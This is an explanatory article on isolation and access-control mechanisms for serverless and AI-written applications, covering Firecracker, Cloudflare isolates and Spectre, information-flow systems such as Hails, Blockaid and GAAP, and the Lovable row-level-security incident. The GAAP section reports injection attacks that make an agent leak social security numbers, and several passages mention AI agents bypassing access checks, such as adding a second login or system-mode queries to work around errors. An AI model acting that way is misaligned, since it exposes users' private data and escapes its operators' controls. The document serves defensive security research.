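For more than a decade, cloud companies have run customers' code inside boundaries enforced from outside that code, as Java's maintainers now recommend. On these "serverless" services, the customer uploads application code, and the provider runs the machines and isolates customers from one another. The boundaries have held up well, but customers still make mistakes in the decisions left to them.

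### What customers stopped doing

A company that rents a server for its expense application has to install an operating system, set up a web server and encryption, and apply security patches for as long as the application runs. Since 2014, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered an alternative called Lambda, which runs a customer's function whenever a request or other event arrives. According to AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS manages the infrastructure, operating system and application platform. All of Lambda's public interfaces use TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The customer remains responsible for the code and what that code may access.

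On Cloudflare Workers, a separate program decrypts each request before the runtime receives it. The runtime never holds the TLS keys, so a flaw in a customer's code can't leak them.

Patching has probably benefited the most. When Google fixes a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine behind Workers, the fix is public and attackers can use it to find the flaw. An office manager with a rented server might never hear about the flaw, but Cloudflare says it installs such fixes within 24 hours. Google once took 33 days to get them into its Chrome browser, and later cut that to 15.

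But providers patch only the software they supply. In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of 145.5 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications (Alpernas, Flanagan and colleagues, 2018, *Secure Serverless Computing Using Dynamic Information Flow Control*). An outdated copy of Struts that a customer uploaded to Lambda would still have that flaw.

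### Firecracker's small virtual machines

Lambda at first gave each customer dedicated virtual machines and used containers inside them to separate that customer's functions, according to AWS's *Firecracker* announcement. AWS didn't want to rely on containers to separate customers, because containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let code escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who compromises it still has to break through the software that imitates the hardware.

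Dedicated machines were secure but wasteful. A function may need only 128 MB of memory, so a large server with about a terabyte could hold 8,000 of them. But under QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, each virtual machine uses an extra 131 MB, and the overhead for 8,000 of them would fill the server by itself.

AWS therefore wrote a smaller program, which Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) describe in *Firecracker*. It supports only the few devices that a cloud function needs and leaves out displays, speakers and USB. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) gives its size as 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU. Firecracker therefore comes much closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that the enforcing component be small enough to check, although it also depends on the virtualization code in the Linux kernel.

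Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker virtual machine adds about 3 MB of memory overhead, or 24 GB for 8,000 machines. It starts in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to create it. The main weakness they measured was disk speed, at about 13,000 operations per second on hardware capable of 340,000.

A request to Lambda goes through these steps:

1. A routing service looks for a machine that already has the function loaded and is free.
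2. If it finds none, a placement service reserves space on a server, and Firecracker starts a new virtual machine there.
3. The virtual machine runs the function and returns the answer.
4. It then waits for the next request to the same function, so that the next user doesn't have to wait for a new machine to start.

Another program, the jailer, puts Firecracker itself in a sandbox before the customer's code starts. Code that escaped from the virtual machine would still have to get out of this second sandbox.

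### Isolates and the processor's side channel

Cloudflare wanted every customer's application to run in every one of its locations, some of which have only a few machines. Each machine therefore has to hold thousands of applications and switch between them thousands of times a second. Cloudflare estimates that giving each application its own operating-system process could take ten times as much processor time. Instead, it runs many applications in one process, each in its own isolate, and relies on V8 to keep them out of each other's memory.

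Sharing a process between customers makes a flaw in V8 more dangerous, because the victim's data is in the same process as the attacker's code. Cloudflare limits the damage by grouping customers according to how much it trusts them. For example, a customer on the free plan never shares a process with one on the enterprise plan.

Sharing a process also makes Spectre attacks harder to stop. These attacks exploit the way modern processors save time, so they work even if V8 has no bugs. A processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it read may remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker can make the processor read another customer's memory this way, then infer the contents by timing later operations.

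The attack requires precise timing, so Cloudflare keeps the current time fixed while a Worker computes, at the moment of its last input or output. Workers also can't run several threads at once, because one thread could act as a clock for another. Browsers can't easily remove such features, since existing websites depend on them, but Workers never had them. A platform for AI-written code could make similar choices before any applications depend on these features.

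In 2021, Cloudflare added a detector that checks processor activity for signs of Spectre and moves suspicious programs into separate processes. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen report trying to defeat these defences on the company's live system. Using a clock outside Cloudflare, they read a secret they had planted in another Worker at up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy, compared with 120 bits per hour in an earlier attack.

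At 12 bits per second, an attacker who knows where to look could read a 256-bit encryption key in about 21 seconds, while a gigabyte of expense claims would take more than 20 years. So the danger is to keys and login tokens, which an attacker could then use to reach everything else. The detector missed the attack partly because it acted only after a program had finished, and the attack program could keep running for hours. Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years.

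Cloudflare has since improved the detector and added two more barriers. One is the V8 sandbox, which replaces most memory addresses in a program's data with offsets that can't point outside the program's own area. The other, deployed in September 2025, uses a processor feature that locks regions of memory with keys. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that about 12 keys are available and each isolate gets one at random. If a bug lets one isolate try to read another's memory, it will have the wrong key 92% of the time. The processor then stops the program and Cloudflare receives an alert, so an attacker can't keep trying unnoticed.

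Neither barrier stops Spectre completely, and virtual machines don't either. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) points out that no form of isolation has a complete defence. This is a small risk compared with the flaws in the audits. A model might forget an access check, but it won't write a Spectre attack by accident, so the attacker would have to be another skilled and patient customer of the platform.

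### Separating customers and separating users

AWS treats the company with the expense application as a single customer, or tenant. Firecracker keeps other tenants away from the company's claims but, like any isolation between applications, doesn't protect Ben's claims from Ana.

One user can see another's data even when every database query is correct. Lambda reuses a virtual machine for later requests to the same function, so Ana's request may run in the virtual machine that has just handled Ben's. If the model's code keeps the latest list of claims in a global variable to save time, Ana may receive Ben's list. A test with one user wouldn't reveal the mistake.

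AWS (2025) introduced an option to prevent this. Each request carries a tenant identifier, which can stand for a single user, and Lambda never runs two tenants' requests in the same environment. Previously, developers who wanted one function to serve many tenants had to clean up leftover data themselves. AWS re:Post's *re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a conference session on the feature, repeats the session's argument that advice to developers can't replace a boundary the platform enforces.

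The option separates users' memory but not their access to the database. According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, all tenants share the function's execution role, the set of permissions that AWS gives the function, so code running in Ana's own environment can still query Ben's claims. In the earlier notation, G(a, u) is the same for every u. The customer also supplies the identifier. If the application copies it from Ana's request without checking her login, she can send Ben's identifier instead of her own.

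AWS went further in June 2026 with Lambda MicroVMs, a service specifically for running code written by users or AI. Each user or session gets a Firecracker machine that keeps its memory and files for up to eight hours. In AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, the example command that starts a machine also names its execution role. An operator could therefore start Ana's machine with a role that reaches only Ana's data, which would make G depend on the user. But the operator would have to create such a role for each person and store Ana's data where a role can separate it from Ben's.

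### Execution roles that allow too much

AWS enforces execution roles reliably, but customers decide which permissions the roles grant. For *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured how well customers choose these permissions in 789 open-source Lambda applications from GitHub. They built a tool, PrivLess, that lists every call the code makes to an AWS service, looks up the permission each call needs, and compares the needed permissions with those the role grants.

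One of the applications manages a list of tasks and has five functions, each of which needs only one permission on the tasks table. The developer gave all five the same six permissions, so an attacker who takes over the function that only lists tasks can delete everyone's tasks.

In 699 of the applications (88.6%), all functions shared one policy, and only 52 applications gave each function its own. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Twelve applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, such as permission to switch off logs, and none of the twelve needed them.

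The applications together had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, so in principle 99.65% could be removed. That figure is a poor guide to a typical application, because about 98% of the permissions belonged to 184 applications that used wildcards, such as `s3:*`, which allows every operation on Amazon's file storage. In applications without wildcards, the possible reduction was still 62%.

Wildcards were even more common for resources. In 354 applications, the role allowed at least some operations on any resource in the company's account, so a flaw in the expense application might expose payroll files. Seven applications allowed every operation on every resource, the equivalent of Java's `AllPermission`.

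These counts are probably somewhat too high, because PrivLess can't detect calls made through some third-party libraries and so treats the permissions those calls need as unnecessary. Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran several applications with the reduced roles and found one function that broke for this reason. The sample also leaves out applications that don't define a role in their code.

Cloudflare's bindings would prevent the resource problem but not the one in the task application, because a database binding normally allows deleting as well as reading.

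A platform could also run a tool like PrivLess after every change and generate the role automatically. The analysis took about three minutes per application on average. But a role derived from the code permits every operation in the code, including a deletion that the model added by mistake. PrivLess avoids granting anything new by staying within the developer's original policy, which an office manager wouldn't have written. Even a perfect role wouldn't separate users, because permission to read the tasks table covers everyone's tasks.

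An attacker who takes control of a function can exploit its over-broad role, and customers can leave several ways to take control. A Lambda function may start in response to a web request, an uploaded file or a message from another service, and any of these can contain an attacker's text. If the expense application puts the name of an uploaded receipt into a system command, an attacker can choose a name that runs their own command with all the role's permissions. AWS encrypts the settings where developers often store passwords, but the function must be able to read those passwords, so it can still leak them.

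Customers are also still responsible for checks on individual users. For example, a system called gg compiles software on serverless platforms. Before Alpernas and colleagues modified it, every logged-in user could read all the source code and compiled programs in it.

### Salesforce Apex

Salesforce is the closest commercial precedent for a platform that identifies an application's users. Companies use it to store customer records and extend it with their own code in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. Salesforce isolates the companies from one another, handles login and limits how much computing each company's code may use. In 2026 it began testing a softer daily limit on background jobs. Under the test, jobs above the limit run more slowly instead of failing, until the total reaches twice the limit.

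Salesforce also has permissions for individual people, and they exist before anyone writes code. They provide the detailed G(a, u) that Lambda lacks. If a company kept its expense claims there, object permissions would determine whether Ana may read claims at all, sharing rules would determine which claims she sees, and field-level security would determine whether she may see the bank-account field.

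For years, however, Apex code ignored most of these permissions unless the developer asked for them. Salesforce's *Secure Apex Classes* calls this system mode, in which code runs as if the user had almost every permission. A function for exporting claims might look like this:

```apex
public class ClaimExport {
    public static List<Claim__c> getClaims() {
        return [SELECT Id, Amount__c FROM Claim__c];
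    }
}
```

Under the old defaults, the query would usually return every claim in the company, even to Ana, who can open only her own claims through Salesforce's ordinary pages. The permissions were correct and Salesforce could enforce them, but the query ran without applying them. To respect field permissions, developers originally had to write a loop that checked each field before running the query. Salesforce later reduced this to a few words in the query, but developers still had to remember to add them.

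Salesforce changed the defaults in 2026. According to its *Summer ’26 Release Architect Highlights*, from version 67 of its programming interface, queries run in user mode and classes apply the sharing rules by default. Under version 67, the same export function returns only what Ana may see. Existing code keeps the old behaviour until its developers move it to version 67, since the change can break programs that relied on wider access. Salesforce tells them to test their code as users with restricted access, because tests written for the old defaults may miss such problems. In late 2026, the same Apex code can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on its version number. A service that generates Apex should set the version itself rather than leave it to the model, because models have learned from a lot of older code.

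Even the new default is weaker than a limit the code can't remove, because a query can add `WITH SYSTEM_MODE` and a class can declare itself `without sharing`. An AI agent may well add both to fix an empty page. Triggers, which run automatically when a record changes, always use system mode. System mode is sometimes necessary, as when a trigger counts approvals that Ana isn't allowed to read.

Still, under the new default, developers have to skip a check explicitly. A reviewer can find every `WITH SYSTEM_MODE` with a simple search, which isn't possible for checks that a developer forgot. A platform could also refuse to publish code that contains it until a person approves.

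### Tracking data through serverless functions

Alpernas and colleagues tried to protect an application's users from each other without trusting any of its ordinary code. Their system, Trapeze, uses information-flow control, which tracks data after a program has read it. Row-level security controls whether a function may read Ben's claim, and Trapeze also controls where the function may send the claim afterwards.

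It does this with labels, which usually stand for users or roles. A trusted login service labels each connection, and a function that handles Ana's request gets Ana's label. Every record it writes gets the same label. The function sees only records whose labels are at or below its own, and for all other records the database behaves as if they didn't exist. Data labelled *l* can leave through a connection labelled *m* only if

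l ⊑ m,

which means that whoever may see data labelled *m* may also see data labelled *l*. If the manager's label is above Ana's, the manager's function can read Ana's claim, but it can't email the claim to Ben.

The rule also blocks some things the company wants. When the manager approves Ana's claim, the decision gets the manager's label, so Ana can't see it. Somebody has to write a declassifier, a small trusted function that releases only the words "approved" or "rejected", and another one for the monthly average.

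Trapeze, a system by Alpernas and colleagues, fixes each function's label before the function reads any data, because the usual approach leaks information. In earlier systems, a function's label rose when it read a secret, and the system then blocked its messages to people with lower labels. An attacker could learn one bit from whether a message arrived. Serverless platforms make this leak much worse because they can run many functions at once. The researchers leaked 170 bits per second on Lambda this way. In Trapeze, a function may raise its label while it runs, but can't base that decision on secrets it couldn't already see. The researchers checked their proof of this guarantee by computer.

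They tested Trapeze on three existing applications by replacing some functions with malicious ones, and all the simulated attacks failed. The costs varied a great deal:

| Application | Lines of code | Lines changed | Lines of declassifiers | Extra running time | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 1,300 | 3 | 104 | 52–92% | 18% |
| gg | 8,800 | 2 | 94 | −4% to 8% | 0.4% |
| Image analysis | 95 | 0 | 0 | 10–12% | 2% |

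The negative figure reflects noise in the cloud where gg ran. The shop slowed down most because its functions are short, and starting Trapeze's sandbox added about 100 milliseconds to each call. Modern isolates start much faster, so much of this delay might disappear today. The number of changed lines slightly understates the work involved, because it leaves out moving the shop and gg to Trapeze's own database.

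For the expense application, the declassifiers matter more than the speed because they are the only application code that Trapeze's protection depends on, and a person can realistically review about 100 lines. But Trapeze protects only the secrecy of data, so it wouldn't stop Ana from approving her own claim.

Trapeze seems to have remained a research system, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta still list it as one in 2026. Under AWS's tenant isolation, every user of a function has the same access to data.

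## Research prototypes that enforce data rules on untrusted web code

Trapeze belongs to a line of research systems that protect an application's users from one another even when its code is wrong or hostile. Most of their designers were thinking of careless programmers or untrustworthy companies rather than language models, but they faced the same problem as an AI platform, where code that nobody has checked needs private data to do its job.

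### Hails

Around 2012, outside developers could write apps for platforms such as Facebook that accessed members' data. Members could refuse an app access, but once they granted it, they had no control over what the app did with the data. Giffin, Levy and colleagues (2012) cite a newspaper report that popular apps, including FarmVille, had sent account identifiers to dozens of advertisers and trackers. Their web framework, *Hails*, uses information-flow control to let an app read private data only if it gives up the ability to send that data to anyone the rules don't allow.

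Hails divides an application into two kinds of component. A model-policy module holds a database and the rules for it, and a view-controller answers requests and builds pages. Hails treats view-controllers as mostly untrusted, so in the expense application a language model could write them while a competent person wrote the module. Its rule for claims might look like this:

```haskell
collection "claims" $ do
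  document $ \claim -> do
    readers ==> ("employee" `from` claim)
             \/ ("manager" `from` claim) \/ _Expenses
    writers ==> _Expenses
```

The symbol `\/` means "or", and `_Expenses` stands for the module itself. Hails takes the names from the claim, so each claim gets its own label, made up of a formula S for who may read it and a formula I for who may write it. Every running request also has a label, which becomes stricter as its code reads private data. Data may flow from label ⟨S₁, I₁⟩ to label ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ only if

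S₂ ⇒ S₁ and I₁ ⇒ I₂.

Anyone who may read the data at its destination could also have read it at its source, and anyone who could have written to the source may also write to the destination.

Suppose Ana presses the faulty export button:

1. The Hails server verifies Ana's login cookie and removes it from the request, so the application never sees it. It passes on her name and limits the request to data that could be sent back to her.
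2. The AI-written function asks the module for all claims and gets them with their labels attached.
3. The function opens Ana's claim 1043. From then on, it can send data only to people who may read that claim, so it can't contact an analytics company.
4. The function tries to open Ben's claim 1044. Hails refuses, because Ana may not see that claim.
5. Before the answer leaves the server, Hails checks once more that Ana may see everything the function has read.

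Ana gets an error or her own claims, but never Ben's. A hostile function could contact the analytics company before step 3, but it would have no claims data to send.

Labels can also block legitimate work. Giffin and colleagues note that after their code viewer reads a private file, it may be unable to write to the database. An approval function has to read a claim and then record a decision, so the module would have to write the decision with its own privileges. This part of the module and the part that calculates the monthly average would be trusted code, like Trapeze's declassifiers.

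The trusted computing base also includes the Hails runtime, its web server and the operating system. Developers write applications in Haskell, whose types show whether a function only computes or also communicates. The researchers added a compiler mode that removes the features programs could use to evade those types. About 27% of the modules on a popular Haskell site were safe to import in this mode. In the browser, Hails relied on an extension that every user had to install, which the researchers called the least satisfying part of its security.

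The research prototype Hails ran GitStar, a public code-sharing site that included a wiki, a messaging system and other apps, some by outside developers. In a test of the bare web server, Hails answered 47,577 requests per second. This was 1.7 times slower than Jetty, a Java server, but 28% faster than PHP on Apache. Hails did much worse on database reads, partly because its database library couldn't share a pool of connections.

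Four outside developers reported that Hails made it easier to be sure no check was missing, but that they had trouble learning to write the rules. One developer's blog application leaked unpublished posts because the developer had accidentally made the posts themselves search keys, which Hails lets anyone who can read a collection see. The researchers then designed the simpler rule language shown above, which developers found easier to understand.

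### Jacqueline

Jacqueline, a framework based on the Python web framework Django, never refuses a read. Yang, Hance and colleagues (2015), in *Precise, Dynamic Information Flow for Database-Backed Applications*, designed it to keep a secret and a public version of each private value and to compute with both. Suppose claim 1043 is for $240, and people who may not see the amount should see 0. Jacqueline represents the amount as

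⟨k ? 240 : 0⟩,

where k is true or false depending on who is looking. If the code adds a $10 fee, the result is ⟨k ? 250 : 10⟩. If it searches for claims above $200, the result is a list that contains claim 1043 for some viewers and is empty for others. When the page is ready, Jacqueline applies the rule to the viewer and shows the permitted version.

As in Trapeze, the protection continues after the data leaves the database. If the code writes "high spender" in Ana's public profile because of the amount, the profile also has two versions, and her colleagues see the one without the remark.

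Computing with every version can be slow because n independent labels can produce up to 2ⁿ versions. A page listing eight courses and their instructors took 64 seconds. Jacqueline therefore assumes that the viewer is the logged-in user and drops the versions that person won't see, which reduced the time to 0.19 seconds.

With this shortcut, pages in a conference management system took at most about 1.75 times as long as in an ordinary Django version. Some were slightly faster, because Jacqueline applied each rule only once. The rules took 106 lines of code, compared with 130 in Django, and a reviewer had to check 200 lines instead of 575. Yang and colleagues used the system to run an academic workshop, and two students built a course manager and a health record system. The students found the approach promising but objected to the repetitive code it required.

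Jacqueline can't use the database's own sum and count functions, because they would mix the secret and public versions of the data. If the framework calculated the monthly average instead, Ana's result would count her colleagues' claims as 0, so the average would again need a trusted exception.

Jacqueline also assumes that the programmer isn't malicious. Both versions are unprotected in the program's memory and in the database, so code that bypasses the framework can read everything. A model might bypass it without malice, as when the agent in the audit added a second login to get around an error. A platform could probably prevent this by making the framework the code's only route to the database, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

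### Blockaid

Hails and Jacqueline both require an application written for their framework. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Blockaid*, wanted to protect existing ones. Blockaid checks each query on its way to the database and blocks it if the answer could reveal too much. The rules are themselves queries, called views, that together define what a user may see:

```sql
-- Employees see their own claims
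SELECT * FROM claims WHERE employee_id = ?Me;
-- and the receipts for those claims
SELECT r.* FROM receipts r JOIN claims c ON r.claim_id = c.id
WHERE c.employee_id = ?Me;
```

Suppose the application asks for the receipts for claim 1043. Blockaid blocks this query if it comes on its own, even if the claim is Ana's, because no earlier query result shows that it is. If the application first looks for claim 1043 among Ana's claims and finds it, Blockaid records the result and allows the receipts query.

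More precisely, let Q₁, …, Qₙ be the earlier queries in the same request and O₁, …, Oₙ their answers. Blockaid allows a new query Q only if, for every two possible databases D₁ and D₂,

V(D₁) = V(D₂) for every view V, and Qᵢ(D₁) = Qᵢ(D₂) = Oᵢ for every i, together imply Q(D₁) = Q(D₂).

A solver looks for two databases that match in everything Ana is allowed to know but give different results for Q. If it proves that no such pair exists, the result of Q can't reveal anything she isn't allowed to know.

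The faulty export queries every claim, so Blockaid returns an error, whereas row-level security returns only Ana's claims. Zhang and colleagues prefer errors because people may draw wrong conclusions from data with missing rows. Errors may also suit vibe coding, since an office manager who sees one while testing can paste it into the chat with the model. The point about vibe coding is a guess, because the researchers tested only code written by people.

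Blockaid was tested on three open-source applications: a social network, an online shop and a course manager. Solving is slow, so Blockaid stores each decision in a general form that also covers other users and records. The last three columns give the median loading time of the page that was slowest without these stored decisions.

| Application | Views | Lines of code changed | Original | With stored decisions | Without them |
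|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diaspora* (social network) | 108 | 19 | 0.17 s | 0.18 s | 2.6 s |
| Spree (shop) | 84 | 64 | 0.16 s | 0.17 s | 39 s |
| Autolab (courses) | 57 | 96 | 0.46 s | 0.50 s | 72 s |

On the pages tested, Blockaid added 2–12% to the loading time once it had stored its decisions, and it never wrongly blocked a query. But it has to run its solver once for each new kind of query, and a model that changes the application several times a day may produce many new ones. A platform could run the application's tests after each change so that users don't have to wait for the solver.

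Writing the rules took far more effort than changing the code. One researcher spent about a month on the rules for Spree, mostly working out what the application was supposed to allow. While working on Autolab's rules, the researchers found two faulty access checks in the application. They also made a mistake in the rules that let an instructor see the assignments for every course. They noticed it when they read one of Blockaid's stored decisions, so reading these decisions may be a useful way to review rules.

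Blockaid controls only what users can read, so it wouldn't stop Ana from approving her own claim. It also relies on the application to report who is logged in, so an AI platform would have to supply the identity itself. Because Blockaid treats a sum as if it revealed every amount, it would block the monthly average unless a view let everyone see the amounts, perhaps without the names.

### Contextual autoescaping

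None of these systems prevents the attack in which Ben hides a script in a claim's description and his manager's browser runs it. Injection was among the most common kinds of flaw Deng and colleagues found, and contextual autoescaping can prevent much of it without relying on the application to do so.

The usual defence against injection is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning to the browser or database. The right replacement depends on where the text goes, so programmers often choose the wrong one or forget it. Samuel, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Compile-time Security Analysis and Optimization of Sensitive String Producers*, propose that programming languages leave the choice to a library. A programmer or model would write:

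```
html"<a href=${claim.receiptLink}>${claim.description}</a>"
```

The library reads the fixed parts from left to right and keeps track of the context. A web address belongs after `href=`, so the library filters out addresses that would run a script and adds the missing quotation marks. Ordinary text belongs after `>`, so the library turns each `<` in the description into `&lt;`. The manager then sees Ben's script as harmless text. Similar libraries can build database queries.

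The result has the type `SafeHtml`, which code can obtain only through the library. If the web server accepts `SafeHtml` but not plain text, a program that skips the library won't compile. A platform could supply such a server and keep the library where the model can't edit it. The defence would then depend on the library and the compiler, which one group of specialists can maintain for every application. Escaping wouldn't help with access control, because Ana could still read Ben's claims.

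The compiler can choose the escaping in advance, so only the replacements themselves take time when the page loads. It can also warn about ambiguous templates, and Samuel and colleagues expect AI models to use these warnings to correct their code. This is plausible because concrete feedback helped in the Cedar experiments, but they didn't test it. They have a working proof of concept in Temper, a language their company develops, but haven't measured any AI-written code.

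The evidence for autoescaping is much stronger. Samuel and colleagues report that an earlier version in Google's template systems greatly reduced script injection in large production applications. Popular tools such as React, a library for building web pages, also provide part of the protection. React escapes ordinary text, but it only began to warn about links that run scripts in 2019 and blocked them in a later version.

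### GAAP

Researchers have recently returned to information-flow control as a defence for AI agents, which often handle passwords and personal data. Stanley, Verma and colleagues built GAAP, a system designed on the assumption that the model, its instructions and the company running the model may all be hostile (*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, 2026).

When a user asks the agent to check in for a flight, the model writes a short Python program instead of calling the airline directly. GAAP keeps the user's date of birth and other details in a private database and shows the model only the names of these fields. Before running the program, GAAP checks which details could reach which outside services. If the program is about to send the date of birth to the airline for the first time, GAAP asks the user and can save the answer.

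GAAP also keeps a log of what it has sent. If the airline later returns a confirmation, GAAP treats it as possibly containing the passport number the user gave, and checks before the agent emails it to someone else. Without further information, it would have to treat every response as possibly containing everything the service had ever received. Hand-written annotations narrow this down, for instance by recording that a restaurant's ordering service never returns passwords. GAAP relies on these annotations, its own analysis and the user's answers being correct.

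The researchers tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks and three attacks: instructions to add the user's social security number to every call, to add a phone number to every email, or to replace the phone number with the social security number. None succeeded against GAAP. Against an unprotected agent, the first attack succeeded in 75% of tasks and the other two succeeded in every task where they were possible, though the third was possible in only two of the 20 tasks.

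The test was small for such a strong guarantee. The attacks were meant to trick the model into sending data openly, and none involved hiding the data from GAAP's analysis. A hostile model might try to hide it, and Python programs are hard to analyse completely because the language is so flexible.

With GAAP, the agent completed 76% of tasks, compared with 81% without it, and took 13% longer on average. On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, it completed 64.6% with GAAP and 80.1% without it. GAAP also interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks to ask for approval. The interruptions should become less frequent as GAAP stores more answers, but people who see many of these requests may start approving them without reading.

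Asking the user works for a personal assistant because the data belongs to that user. In the expense application, Ana can't be the one who decides whether she may see Ben's claims, so the company would still have to write the rules in advance. GAAP protects only the secrecy of data, so it wouldn't stop an agent from recording the wrong decision on a claim.

### Why programmers seldom used these systems

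There seems to be no good study of why such systems remained rare. Most explanations come from researchers promoting an alternative. Zhang and colleagues blame the need for specialized frameworks, while Samuel and colleagues blame the trouble of adding separate tools. Row-level security and React's escaping, the parts that did spread, support both explanations because they work inside tools that programmers already use.

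Rewriting probably matters much less when a model creates an application from scratch, though this is conjecture. There is no old code to convert, and the platform's operator can choose one framework for every application. Office managers who never see the code have no reason to care which framework it uses.

Some direct evidence suggests that unfamiliar languages are also less of an obstacle. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova had models write Haskell programs that must pass the compiler's type checks before they run. If a program fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. They enforced information-flow rules with an unmodified version of LIO, the library that Hails uses. Their agents completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL's, an earlier system that tracks data through AI-written code. Two other designs, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer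 Agents* (2026) and *LACUNA* (2026), use the compiler for Scala, another strictly typed language, to control which resources AI-written code can use. But these programs carry out single tasks for an agent, and it is still unknown whether a model could maintain a whole expense application in Haskell through months of changes.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues that data systems should enforce data-flow rules so that agent developers don't have to, but this only changes where the rules are kept, and somebody still has to write them. A model could draft Spree's 84 views in minutes instead of a month, but as with Cedar, some would probably be wrong. A wrong rule can leak data even when Hails enforces it perfectly, as with the blog posts. The office manager at least already knows what the company wants, while the researcher working on Spree had to find out.

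Labels that spread too far cause problems no matter who writes the code. *APPA* (2026) reports that an agent whose label can only get stricter can become permanently stuck after reading one untrusted document. With a way to recover, such as inspecting the document in a separate confined step, agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The problem was manageable in the cases tested, although a 64% completion rate would frustrate many users.

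Labels may spread even further in applications that call a language model. *GIF* (2026) argues that the usual rules for passing on labels fail when a model processes the data, and proposes measuring how much each input affects the output. GAAP cautiously gives its helper model's output the labels of everything the model received. Under this rule, if the expense application used a model to summarize the month's claims, the summary would carry every employee's label, and Ana couldn't read it even if it mentioned only the total.

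## Incidents caused by wrong rules and by broken platforms

Platforms that enforce access rules have exposed private data in two ways. In some incidents, somebody wrote the wrong rule or forgot to write one, and in others the platform failed to enforce a correct rule. A wrong or missing rule usually exposes one application, and the application's owner can fix it. A flaw in the platform can expose every application on it at once, and the owners have to wait for the company that runs the platform to fix it.

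### How a public key can be safe

In 2025, applications built with Lovable typically had no server of their own between the browser and the database. If the expense application works this way, Ana's browser sends its queries directly to a web interface that Supabase, the hosted database service, runs in front of the tables. Each query includes a key that any visitor can copy from the browser code.

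This key is public by design, unlike a database password. It identifies the project and gives a query only the rights of the role `anon`, which represents an anonymous visitor. When Ana logs in, her browser adds her login token, and her queries then run under the role `authenticated` with her identity attached. PostgreSQL controls these roles' access in two layers, as Supabase's *Securing your API* explains. Grants determine which tables a role can use, and row-level security determines which rows.

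For years, Supabase's defaults let both roles read, add and change rows in every new table. Row-level security was then the only thing protecting the claims from a stranger with the public key. For the expense table, the author needs at least this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE claims ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Employees see their own claims"
ON claims FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING ( (SELECT auth.uid()) = employee_id );
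```

The first statement turns row-level security on. The second is the ownership rule described earlier, in Supabase's form, where `auth.uid()` takes the user's identity from the login token. PostgreSQL now refuses everything that no policy allows, so nobody can change a claim until the author adds a policy for changes. Small differences in these lines have large effects:

| State of the claims table | What a stranger with the public key can read | What Ana can read |
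|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | Every claim | Every claim |
| On, with no policy | Nothing | Nothing |
| On, with the policy above | Nothing | Her own claims |
| On, with `USING (true)` for all roles | Every claim | Every claim |

The application may look the same to Ana in three of these four cases, because its own query selects only her claims. She would notice a problem only in the second case, when her page is empty.

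### The Lovable sites

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that a Lovable-built site called Linkable would give anyone its whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Linkable turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer writes in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he first blamed the key in the browser, then learned that the key was supposed to be public and that the rules limiting which rows each user could read were missing.

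Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the home page of every site in Lovable's public showcase and tested whether the requests each page made would return more data than the page had asked for. Of 1,645 sites, 170 (10.3%) had inadequate rules, at 303 endpoints (addresses that accept requests). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* repeats these figures from the Replit employees' report and did not involve a new scan.

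The true share of faulty sites may well have been higher. The script examined only home pages and never logged in, so it would have missed tables that load only after login. The total of 1,645 probably also includes sites with no database. On the other hand, a table that anyone can read is harmless if the site's owner meant to publish it, and Palmer doesn't explain how the scan separated such tables from private ones. Three of the six example endpoints are functions that return a key or token, and row-level security doesn't necessarily control what a function returns.

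Two months later, Palmer tested Linkable again. The site now restricted logged-in users, but anyone could still read every row and add new ones without logging in. Palmer added a record marked as paid without paying. A Lovable employee maintained the site, so a lack of technical skill can't explain the mistake.

Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, but it might not have protected the payment field. Palmer, in *CVE-2025-48757*, points out that row-level security works only on whole rows. In the expense application, a policy might let employees edit their own claims, so that Ana can correct a wrong date. She could then also change her claim's status to "approved", because the status is in the same row. Palmer recommends putting sensitive fields in a separate table with its own rules, or using PostgreSQL's column permissions. A language model could do either, but it first has to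 interpret "employees can edit their claims" as not covering every field.

Lovable acknowledged Palmer's report on 24 March but, according to Palmer, never gave a substantive reply. On 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same problem and described it publicly. Lovable released a security scanner ten days later. Palmer says the scanner checked only whether a table had a policy, so a policy of `USING (true)` would have passed. Palmer published the flaw on 29 May.

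### Who is responsible for a missing rule

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-48757 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* marks the flaw as "Disputed" because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

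Lovable has a point, because only the customer knows whether a table of names is a confidential client list or the programme of a public conference. The company was less defensive in a post on X quoted in *Bad Vibes Code*, where it wrote that it had become much better at building secure applications but was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security".

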